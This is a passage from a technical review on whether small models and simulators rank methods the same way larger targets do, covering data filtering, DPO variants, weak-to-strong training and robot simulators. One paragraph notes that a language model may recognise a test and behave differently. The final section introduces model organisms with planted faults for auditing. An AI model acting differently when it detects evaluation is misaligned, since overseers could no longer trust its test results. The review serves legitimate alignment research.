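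Replay doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) used replay with seven policies and got a ρ of 0.53. Its reported rates imply that only 9 of the 105 real runs succeeded, and that the world model reproduced three of those. An older model reproduced none, yet its predicted success rates were off by only 7.6 points on average, because predicting failure is nearly always right when success is rare. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found a related problem with unfamiliar objects, where all the policies did so badly that they were hard to tell apart.

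The world model in *WorldEval* did much better than visual matching on the same three tasks, with a rank violation of 0.044 and a correlation of 0.942. Its input is each policy's internal signals instead of its movements. This choice was crucial, since one alternative way of encoding the movements gave a correlation of −0.86, close to a complete reversal. However, the simulator has learned only the signals of certain policies, so its accuracy for a new kind of policy is uncertain.

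### Using a simulator to improve a policy

Ranking finished policies is easier than using the scores to develop better ones. Citing Barreiros and colleagues (2025), Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Contact-Anchored Policies* that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to find changes that improve both the simulated score and the real robot's performance.

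They solved this by making the simulator more varied rather than more realistic. EgoGym has simple graphics but generates a new scene each time, drawing on 915 objects for its picking task, so a policy can't do well by adapting to a few scenes. In one round, a policy often grasped an object in the simulator but barely lifted it. The researchers traced this to training recordings in which the gripper paused after grasping, removed those frames, and got a better policy.

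The developers then sent four successive versions to an evaluator who didn't know the simulated results. Real and simulated success rates agreed closely. Because the test was blind, the evaluator could not have favoured the expected winner, but four versions is a small sample. The developers had also fixed faults that they could recognise as real, a safeguard that a search keeping whatever scored highest would lack.

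### What carries over to other testbeds

The sliding robot closely resembles a problem in AlpacaFarm, where one simulated rater's overly consistent labels favoured the method that relied most on its reward model. In both cases the testbed offered an advantage that the target setting lacked, and some methods gained more from it than others. Developers of any testbed can look for such advantages before measuring a correlation. They can also do what the gift-wrap experiment did, using the testbed to predict a difference between two methods and then checking that prediction in the target setting. SIMPLER's weaker results with newer policies are a reason to repeat the validation when the methods change.

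Tuning for predictivity is harder to copy because it needs results from the target setting. Kadian and colleagues could get theirs in about a week by running the robot, but an alignment team whose target is a future model has none. The team can still remove a flaw like sliding, which it can recognise as wrong without any data. However, it cannot discover that a less realistic setting, such as perfect movement, predicts better.

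Robot policies are also simpler test subjects than language models. Octo-Base failed with the wrong-coloured arm because the images confused it, not because it recognised the simulation, and changing the colours largely fixed the problem. A language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Making the test more realistic corrects that error only if the model can no longer tell the test from real use.

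## Why can two methods change places as models grow?

A small language model works in much the same way as the large one it stands for, but testing two methods on it can still give the wrong ranking. One method may be better for small models and the other for large ones. The researchers may have used settings that suit only one of the methods. Or the small models may be too weak, or their scores too noisy, to show which method is better.

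These causes can affect post-training algorithms such as DPO, but the best measurements concern pretraining data, the text a language model learns from before any fine-tuning. Here the methods are datasets, or corpora, which differ in their sources and in how strictly they exclude poor or repeated text. Developers often compare corpora by loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token), where a token is a word or part of one. Lower loss is better. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

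### Crossing curves

Suppose that the errors of two methods fall with model size N, in billions of parameters, as follows:

error of A = 0.20 + 0.40/√N,

error of B = 0.10 + 0.60/√N.

| N | Error of A | Error of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | A |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | A |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.25 | B |

Method B does worse than method A in small models, but as models grow its error can fall to 0.10, while A's can't fall below 0.20. A team that tests only at one billion parameters will choose A, and repeating the test at that size will make the team more confident in that choice.

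Testing a second size gives a hint that B may overtake A, because A's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.0414 between one and two billion parameters. But a lead can shrink without ever disappearing, as A's would if B's error were 0.20 + 0.60/√N. Even a team that knows the shape of the curves needs precise measurements to predict where they cross. If it overestimates A's lead at two billion parameters by 0.02, the predicted crossing moves from 4 billion to about 17 billion. If it overestimates the lead by 0.03, it will predict no crossing.

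Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found crossings like this when they tested whether filtering web text helps. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the text and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, often with many passes over the same text.

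The unfiltered text gave the worst loss of the six datasets with little computation and the best with the most. In models with 15 million parameters, it seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training. In models with 330 million or more, it overtook all five, and did so earlier in training as the models grew. A team that tested only the smallest models could therefore choose the wrong data for a larger one, however long it trained them.

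Part of the reason is probably supply. DCLM-Baseline leaves only about 14 million tokens of this sample, so a long training run has to go over them hundreds or thousands of times. Mohri and colleagues also suggest that a large model can handle poor text with components that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the room. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks with non-overlapping inputs. The model's rank r is the number of independent patterns it can represent, and its lowest possible error is

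noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₚ,

where σ₁ to σₚ are the strengths of the p patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. If r is at least p, the model can learn every pattern, including those in the junk. If r is smaller, it must leave out the weakest patterns, and some of those may be useful.

An experiment in which researchers added documents with their words shuffled into random order fits this explanation. The added documents made models with 15 million parameters worse, whatever the amount. At 330 million parameters, nearly all the mixtures eventually gave a lower loss than the original sample alone. Greater capacity would not help with text that looks reliable but is false. Mohri and colleagues note that if a model reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France, it will probably learn it.

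They project that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the text, at about 10³⁰ operations. This is about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs, so filtering is still the better choice for current budgets. The projection relies on samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

Other studies disagree about whether the best filter changes at smaller budgets. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that the best share of text to keep grows in proportion to C^0.25 in one collection and C^0.14 in another, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best share would be about 1.8 times as large in the first collection and 1.4 times as large in the second. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds no clear trend after accounting for noise, and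 attributes the disagreement to the other study's reliance on extrapolation.

### Predicting a crossing from small models

In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) asked how often to repeat a scarce 100-million-token corpus when mixing it with general web text. More repetition allows longer training, but too much can make a model worse on new text of the same kind.

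On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, sixteen passes gave a lower loss than eight in models with 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.10 lower with eight passes, and at 520 million it was 0.52 lower. Wang and Kanamori repeated the largest comparison with six new pairs of runs and got a difference of 0.51. Eight passes gave the lower loss in all twelve pairs, so the reversal was not due to chance.

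They also give an exact condition for a flip. If method B leads method A by m at the small size, the order reverses at the large size when

(change in B's loss) − (change in A's loss) > m,

where each change is the method's loss at the large size minus its loss at the small one.

To predict the changes, Wang and Kanamori describe the loss with one term that falls as repetition increases and another that rises. The rising term becomes relatively more important in larger models. The advantage of fewer passes over more passes is then

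N^η × (D × N^q − C),

where C, D and q are positive. The part in brackets grows steadily with N, so it can change sign only once. Within the range where this description holds, two repetition counts can swap places at most once.

They train models at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extend the trend for each repetition count to the target size, and test the three most promising counts there. They tried this on medical and legal text, and the three counts included the best of the seven in the original comparison at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Choosing the count that did best at 80 million would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 on the medical text and 2.49 on the legal text. Keeping the three best counts at 80 million without looking at the trend would have raised it by 0.21 and 0.66.

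Testing only the three chosen counts at 520 million parameters would take 66% less computation than testing all seven, even including the small runs. Choosing a single winner in advance was less reliable. For Proof-Pile-2, a curve fitted to the small models predicted that four passes would be best at that size, but eight were better.

### Settings that favour one dataset

Two datasets can also swap places without any change in model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on either DCLM, a filtered web corpus, or a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. They compared the datasets at two similar learning rates, which set how far the parameters move at each training step. DCLM gave a better loss and a better average score on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter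 version did better on both measures at the higher rate.

Researchers usually train on every dataset with the same settings to make the comparison fair. But those settings may suit one dataset better than another, and a developer will normally tune them after choosing the data. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that datasets should be compared by the lowest loss each can reach with its own best settings.

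They explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. Let η be the learning rate. The step reduces the loss on a separate set of validation text by approximately

ηa − ½η²b,

where a measures how well the direction that improves the model on the training data matches the direction that improves it on the validation text. The second term is a correction for curvature, since the benefit of moving in a given direction changes along the way. In this invented example, dataset 1 has the better direction but also the larger correction.

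| Dataset | a | b | Reduction at η = 0.1 | Reduction at η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The two methods change places at η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂), or about 0.17. As η decreases, the correction shrinks faster than the first term, so the ranking depends almost entirely on a.

The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ instead of the typical 3 × 10⁻⁴. These models learn too slowly to be useful themselves, but ranking the datasets by their losses may still give the right order. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets, which form 253 pairs, and tuned the large models separately for each dataset.

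| Small models | Large model | Learning rate of small models | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and OPT (125 million each) | GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Below 0.75 |
| Pythia (70 million) | GPT-2 Large | 10⁻³ | Below 0.75 |
| All three | GPT-2 Large | Below 10⁻⁴ | Above 0.92 |
| GPT-2 (125 million) | Pythia (1 billion) | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ | Above 0.95 |

The last row has two rates because the paper's introduction gives 10⁻⁵ for this result, while the caption to the plot of the two rankings gives 10⁻⁶.

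Another measurement supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues summed *a* over the first 2,000 steps of the small models' training and ranked the datasets by the total. This ranking correlated at about 0.88 with the tuned large models' results, even at learning rates where ranking by the small models' loss correlated below 0.4.

However, some of the 253 comparisons were probably easy. Ten of the datasets came from the Pile, a large text collection that also supplied the validation text. Training with a very small learning rate mostly measures how closely a dataset resembles the validation text, so it should easily separate these ten from unrelated web text. The remedy also improved agreement on most of the benchmarks, which is better evidence that it works generally.

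Wang and colleagues prove that a small learning rate preserves the order of two datasets in random-feature models. These are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. The proof assumes squared error, noiseless labels and a relationship that an infinitely wide network of this type could learn exactly. The network must also be wide enough and train for enough steps, but the proof doesn't give usable thresholds for either. The learning rate must be small, but not so small that the network barely learns.

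Training a real language model changes all its layers, so the proof doesn't cover it. The experiments used large models of at most about a billion parameters and never repeated any text, so they don't show whether using a small learning rate would have predicted the flips that Wang and Kanamori found.

The choice between filtered and unfiltered text can also depend on training settings. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compared repeated passes over filtered text with training on the larger collection it came from. It reports that the filtered text did significantly better at the largest budget once the researchers adjusted weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) to suit the amount of repetition. Mohri and colleagues also tuned weight decay, so a poor choice of this setting probably doesn't explain their crossings.

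Similar problems affect comparisons of optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that common default settings can change which optimiser ranks higher, and that some optimisers need a new learning rate for larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and Ma carefully tuned ten optimisers at four model sizes. The best alternatives trained models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Their lead shrank but didn't disappear, so these results don't show whether the order would reverse in a larger model.

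### Models too weak to show a difference

A small model may be unable to do a task, whichever dataset it was trained on. On 1,000 questions with four possible answers each, a model that guesses will score 25%, give or take about 1.4 points. Two such models will usually have different scores, but their order is meaningless because of this floor effect.

A model's probabilities may contain useful information even when its answer is wrong. Suppose a model trained on one corpus gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and a model trained on another gives it 0.20, but both give one of the wrong answers 0.40. Both models get the question wrong, so their accuracy is the same, although the second has learned more.

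In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues measured how much these problems matter. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points. They ranked the corpora by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The order at 150 million parameters matched the order at 1 billion for about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora and was reversed for about 60 pairs. Training a 150-million-parameter model took about 2% of the computation of training a 1-billion-parameter model.

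The result varied widely between benchmarks. The school science questions in ARC Easy gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the best continuation of a text, the rankings began to improve only after computation passed a threshold. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was of little use until the researchers tested partly trained versions of the large models.

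Magnusson and colleagues then tried to predict the large models' results from trends over several sizes. Their standard approach first fits a scaling law,

loss = A/C^α + E,

where C is the amount of computation and A, α and E are fitted separately for each corpus. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted loss into accuracy. Unlike a ranking at one size, this can predict a crossing. But none of the eight versions they tried made better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same total computation. Even when they used every size below 1 billion, the standard version was off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, enough to reverse two similar corpora.

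The success of single-size rankings suggests crossings were fairly uncommon among these corpora. The measured trends did cross often, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. Wang and Kanamori probably did better with several sizes because they predicted loss instead of accuracy, some of their differences were very large, and they kept three candidates. *DataDecide* also used the same training settings for every corpus at each size, so its ranking of the corpora at 1 billion parameters might change if the settings were tuned for each corpus.

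### Better measurements from small models

Ranking small models by the probability they give to correct answers can avoid the floor effect in accuracy. With this measure, Magnusson and colleagues predicted the better of two corpora more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, using 0.01% of the target model's computation. On two programming benchmarks, small models' accuracy was almost useless for choosing a corpus, but their probabilities gave the right choice for about 80% of pairs. The probabilities did not help in mathematics.

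Accuracy tended to give better rankings than probabilities when the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's computation. A model can raise the probability of the right answer while raising that of a wrong one even more, which would improve its probability score but not its accuracy.

The later rBridge method, from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), scores small models on worked solutions instead of just final answers. It measures how well a small model predicts each token of a solution written by a stronger model, and gives more weight to tokens to which the stronger model assigned high probability. With models of 3.7 million parameters, it raised pairwise decision accuracy on the *DataDecide* corpora by up to 27%.

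*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) improved on this without using the stronger model's probabilities. Patel, Reddy and colleagues calculated ten statistics for each token and averaged them in eight ways, which gave 80 measures. The best one for the *DataDecide* corpora was how often the solution's next token was among the small model's five most likely choices, with more weight on common tokens. It ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. Ranking small models by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much computation as this measure to do equally well.

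But Patel and colleagues chose this measure after seeing how all 80 performed, so it may do less well on new corpora. In another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks, the best single measure had an average ρ of 0.62 when they chose it using all the results, but only 0.54 when they chose it using four benchmarks and some of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks. No single measure was best for every purpose, and the results on choosing pretraining data cover only multiple-choice tests.

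### How small can the models be?

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less computation. Models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less, still tracked the 760-million models well on four tests but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. The small models' losses could be informative even when their accuracy was no better than guessing.

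A model size that works for choosing between whole datasets may be too small for choosing the text that goes into them. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select individual pieces of training text. The benefit began to fall when the small model used a quarter of the large model's computation, although the selected text was still much better than a random selection.

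## Which alignment methods have changed places at larger scale?

Researchers have compared far fewer post-training methods than datasets across model sizes. Reports that two methods changed order can also mean different things. In a true flip, the method that is clearly better in small models is clearly worse in large ones. Sometimes a method's lead only fades as models grow, so a team that adopts it wastes some effort but does not end up with a worse model. If two methods are practically tied, their order can change by chance.

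### Five methods at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li (2026) ran about 240 training runs for *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, using Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the methods ran in one codebase with the same optimiser, so software differences could not favour any of them. The main score was accuracy on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, and the models trained on other GSM8K problems.

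Li tested five methods at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters: SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. IPO is a version of DPO with a squared loss, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. SimPO learns from pairs of answers but does without DPO's comparison with the starting model. DPO and SimPO both minimise −log σ(h), where

h for DPO = β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₀)/π₀(y₀))],

h for SimPO = β × [average log π per token of y₁ − average log π per token of y₀] − γ.

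Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₀ the rejected one, π the probability under the model being trained and π₀ the probability under the starting model. The constant γ sets how far apart the two answers should be.

| Method | Accuracy at 1.5 billion | Rank | Accuracy at 7 billion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 1 | 76.4% | 5 |
| IPO | 52.2% | 2 | 81.4% | 3 |
| KTO | 51.2% | 3 | 80.2% | 4 |
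| DPO | 49.1% | 4 | 83.9% | 2 |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 5 | 85.8% | 1 |
| Starting model | 31.2% | – | 75.8% | – |

The squared differences in rank sum to 16 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 38, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. Nine of the ten pairs reverse, and only IPO and KTO keep their order. A random ranking would be at least this close to a full reversal about 4% of the time. A team that chose SFT based on the smaller models' results would score 9.4 points lower than with SimPO.

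Testing several small sizes would not have predicted the change in rank. SimPO came last at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trailing SFT by 7.9, 15.7 and 11.5 points. Extrapolating from the first two sizes would have suggested that it would fall further behind.

### Right answers or the right format

These scores come from a strict reading, which counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format. A flexible reading also accepts the number elsewhere in the response. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% on the strict reading and 62.9% on the flexible one. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO also led to a higher strict score and a much lower flexible one.

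With the flexible reading, the reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is much weaker.

| Method | Flexible accuracy at 1.5 billion | Flexible accuracy at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.3% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 43.1% | 81.0% |

The rank correlation ρ is now −0.3, six of the ten pairs of methods reverse order, and SimPO ranks fourth at the larger size. Li attributes much of the strict reversal to format, since SimPO's large model follows the expected format closely and SFT's often doesn't.

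However, SimPO's flexible score at 7 billion parameters is 4.9 points below its strict one, which is odd, because looser scoring should accept at least as many correct answers. Flexible scoring may sometimes pick up the wrong number, for example when a model keeps writing after its answer. If we give every model the higher of its two scores, the models rank as they do under strict scoring at both sizes, but SimPO's lead over SFT in the large models shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.5.

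SFT and DPO change places on both the strict and the flexible reading. In the smaller model, DPO trails SFT by 5.3 points on the strict reading and 5.8 on the flexible one. In the larger model, it leads by 7.4 and 4.7. With 1,319 questions, the standard error of each difference is at most about two points.

### Was model size the cause?

Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, while the main comparison at smaller sizes used full fine-tuning. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, Li trained 3-billion-parameter models both ways. The strict scores for SFT, DPO and SimPO each changed by at most 1.6 points, and their order stayed the same. This makes LoRA a less likely explanation, but it could still matter more in a larger model. Li couldn't test this at 7 billion parameters because the available hardware couldn't run full fine-tuning at that size.

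Fixed settings may also have favoured some methods. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ at every size, and SFT barely changed the largest model's strict score. SimPO used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so h becomes positive only when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by more than 0.5/0.1 = 5. The typical token of the preferred answer must then be about 148 times as probable as that of the rejected one. This extreme target may have contributed to SimPO's poor results in small models.

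*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that settings affect how methods rank. Its researchers retuned every method for small models because the best settings could be very different from those at 7 or 8 billion parameters. The leading method still changed with model size. Two variants of DPO, RPO and RIPO, did best at 135 million parameters, ahead of a third, RDPO. The three were comparable at 360 million, and RDPO clearly won at 1.7 billion. Retuning therefore does not guarantee a stable order, although some of the differences in scores may be luck because the comparison used each method's best training epoch.

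The training data in Li's comparison differed too. SFT used the collection's reference solutions, while the preference methods used model-generated answers. If the larger model generated its own pairs, its preference data may have improved with model size while the reference solutions stayed the same.

A software fault makes random variation harder to judge. Li set different random seeds, but the program that ordered the training data ignored them, so runs with different seeds were usually identical. Li fixed this and retrained all five methods three times at 1.5 billion parameters. The averages for SimPO and DPO were 4.8 and 2.1 points lower than the original results, but the ranking stayed the same. No runs at 7 billion parameters used the fix, so each score there effectively comes from a single run. Neighbouring methods at that size are only 1.1 to 3.8 points apart, and another run could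 easily reorder them.

The comparison at 7 billion parameters also omits SGRPO, the method that did best among the small models. SGRPO is a reinforcement learning method that generates four answers to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. It scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.6 points above SFT, but Li didn't run it on larger models because it needed two processors per run. The true selection regret is unknown, because SGRPO might have come first again.

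The best-supported change in rank is that DPO overtook SFT. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because SFT's lead at smaller scale and DPO's lead at larger scale were both bigger than the repeat runs would suggest, under both ways of reading the answers. SimPO probably overtook SFT too, but that result depends more on how the answers are read. Neither result isolates model size as the cause. Both concern school mathematics, so a team can't use this ranking to determine which method makes a model refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty.

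### A changed order at a single size

The order also changed when Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a second mathematics test with 5,000 harder problems. This comparison included SGRPO but not IPO.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |

The rank correlation ρ between the two rankings is exactly zero. SGRPO falls from first to fourth, and SimPO rises from last to second. But the best and worst MATH scores differ by only 0.54 points, or 27 of 5,000 problems, and the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.9 points. The five models are effectively tied on MATH, and chance alone could explain their order. The useful finding is that a 19-point advantage on the training task nearly disappeared on a related one.

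In Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, none did significantly better than ordinary DPO after correction for 19 comparisons, and only SimPO did significantly worse. The top variant, ORPO, led DPO by 4.1 points, but this was not significant because DPO's own scores varied across five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If another study ranks these variants differently at a larger size, many of the changes could be noise.

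### Learning from a weaker supervisor

One of the clearest changes in a method's usefulness comes from an experiment designed as a testbed for alignment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) asks whether people could train AI systems that are more capable than themselves. A small model takes the place of the people. It labels examples, sometimes incorrectly, and a larger model called the student learns from its labels. The measure of success is

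performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

It is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

The simplest method trains the student to imitate the supervisor's labels. Another method adds a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict a label. Across 22 language tasks, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain imitation with smaller students. But it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

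The likely reason is that a large student has already learned more about the task than its supervisor, so it gains by ignoring some labels. A smaller student has learned less that it can use in place of those labels. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, plain imitation often improved the student at first and then made it worse, as the student started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss reduced this effect.

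The confidence loss's advantage in large students is too big to dismiss, but its disadvantage in small ones is less certain. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the loss on GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards, and found that it helped slightly. That test used different data and a low weight on the added term, so it is not a direct replication. A cautious reading is that the method makes little difference at small scale but a large difference when a strong student learns from a much weaker supervisor, so a team that tested it only on small models could easily discard it.

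Prompting and plain imitation changed places more visibly. The researchers showed the student five examples with the supervisor's labels instead of training it on them. Averaged over seven tasks, prompting worked poorly in smaller students but matched or beat plain imitation in the largest. Imitation with the confidence loss was still generally better than prompting. The models' pretraining text may have included many of these tasks, which would help prompting in particular.

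The ranking also depended on the task. Bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, improved results on chess puzzles, especially for large students. In early trials, it helped little on language tasks and not at all when the students were reward models.

### The alignment tax that became a bonus

An older case concerns whether to do alignment training at all. Many people worried that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines a reward model with an algorithm such as PPO, would impose an "alignment tax" by making models less capable. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters.

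"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" compared models before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score of small models but raised it at 13 and 52 billion parameters. With examples in the prompt, the large models scored about the same before and after. On programming problems, RLHF again hurt small models and helped larger ones, even though the human feedback contained little code. The gains were modest, and adding a suitable prompt to the original programming model worked slightly better.

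Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research confined to small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. If using the model without RLHF counts as a method, then it and RLHF did change places on these tests. But the comparison doesn't show that any two alignment methods would do so.

Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The feedback came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited models of that size better than small ones. The multiple-choice prompts also listed all the options, a format that tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

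### Fast starts and low ceilings

A method can also lose its lead because training goes on for longer, with no change in model size. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time comparing recipes for teaching models to solve mathematics problems, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They describe the share of problems solved after C hours of processor time as

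R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B],

where R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the time needed for half the possible gain and B sets the steepness of the curve. A recipe with a low C_mid improves quickly, but a rival with a higher A can eventually overtake it.

The table gives their fitted values for two such comparisons. The last column follows from the formula.

| Recipe | C_mid (hours) | B | Ceiling A | Share of total gain after 10,000 hours |
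|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 answers per update | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 | 90% |
| 2,048 answers per update | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 46% |
| Responses up to about 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 93% |
| Responses up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 44% |

A team that stopped at 10,000 hours would choose the smaller updates and the shorter responses, and both choices would be wrong for a much longer run. The margin of error on each ceiling is about 0.02, so the ceilings alone barely separate the recipes. But the slower recipes overtook the faster ones when training continued, and also did better on separate mathematics tests.

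These changes were predictable, unlike the reversals in Li's comparison. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run, and it closely predicted the second half. Their longest forecast used the first 50,000 hours to predict performance at 100,000. Such forecasts work only while training remains stable. One common recipe became unstable after 6,000 hours, which a smooth curve fitted to its early progress would not have predicted.

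When the researchers reversed one design choice at a time in their best recipe, nearly every version reached a similar ceiling, so ranking the versions by ceiling would mostly reflect noise. The choices mainly affected how quickly each version reached its ceiling.

Methods that tied in the 8-billion-parameter model did not always tie in a larger one. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer made little difference to the full recipe at 8 billion parameters, but it improved results on Scout, a larger Llama 4 model. CISPO and GSPO, two ways of computing the training loss, performed similarly in the smaller model, but GSPO sometimes collapsed partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8-billion-parameter runs but not the Scout runs. Ranking the methods by final score at small scale would have missed this difference in reliability.

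Other effects fade with scale. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), generating 16 answers per problem instead of 4 helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but brought diminishing returns at 4 and 7 billion. Generating 4 answers did not overtake generating 16. The models came from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

### Safety methods that kept their order

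The best evidence of a stable order on a safety measure comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026). They compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents training pairs from easy to hard, in three stages. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer already resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the reference model in the DPO formula.

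The researchers retrained Qwen3 models whose safety training others had removed. They then measured how often the retrained models gave harmful answers on three tests that differed from the training data, and how often attempts to bypass the models' safeguards succeeded.

| Parameters | Reduction in harmful answers | Reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1.6 points | 5 points |
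| 4 billion | 13 points | 26–27 points |
| 8 billion | 29 points | 26–27 points |

The staged method did better at every size, so testing on the smallest model would have identified the better method. But the team would have had little reason to adopt it, since the two methods differed by only 1.6 points on harmful answers in a single run. In the main experiment, repeated runs of ordinary DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model had standard deviations of 5 to 10 points on the same tests. If runs of the smallest model vary even half as much, its result is close to a tie.

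The middle of the ranking was less stable across model families. Kumar and colleagues compared five training schedules on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with three runs each. The staged method had the lowest average rate of harmful answers in every family, and ordinary DPO had the highest. A simpler schedule, which sorts the pairs from easy to hard without stages, came second on LLaMA and fourth on Qwen and Yi. A team that tests methods on a small model from a different family than its large one may therefore get the wrong ranking, even when size makes no difference.

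In an earlier example, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that learning to rank answers worked much better than imitating good ones, and often improved faster with model size. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested one selected method for each of ten faults on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods still beat no treatment, but rival methods were not tested at the larger size, so we can't tell whether the best choice had changed.

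## Do models with planted behaviours rank auditing tools correctly?

Auditing tools are harder to compare than training methods because auditors search a model for faults that its developer doesn't know about, such as a habit of favouring one country's interests. If a tool finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the tool missed a fault. With a model organism, researchers know what the planted fault is, so they can count how often each tool leads an uninformed auditor to it.

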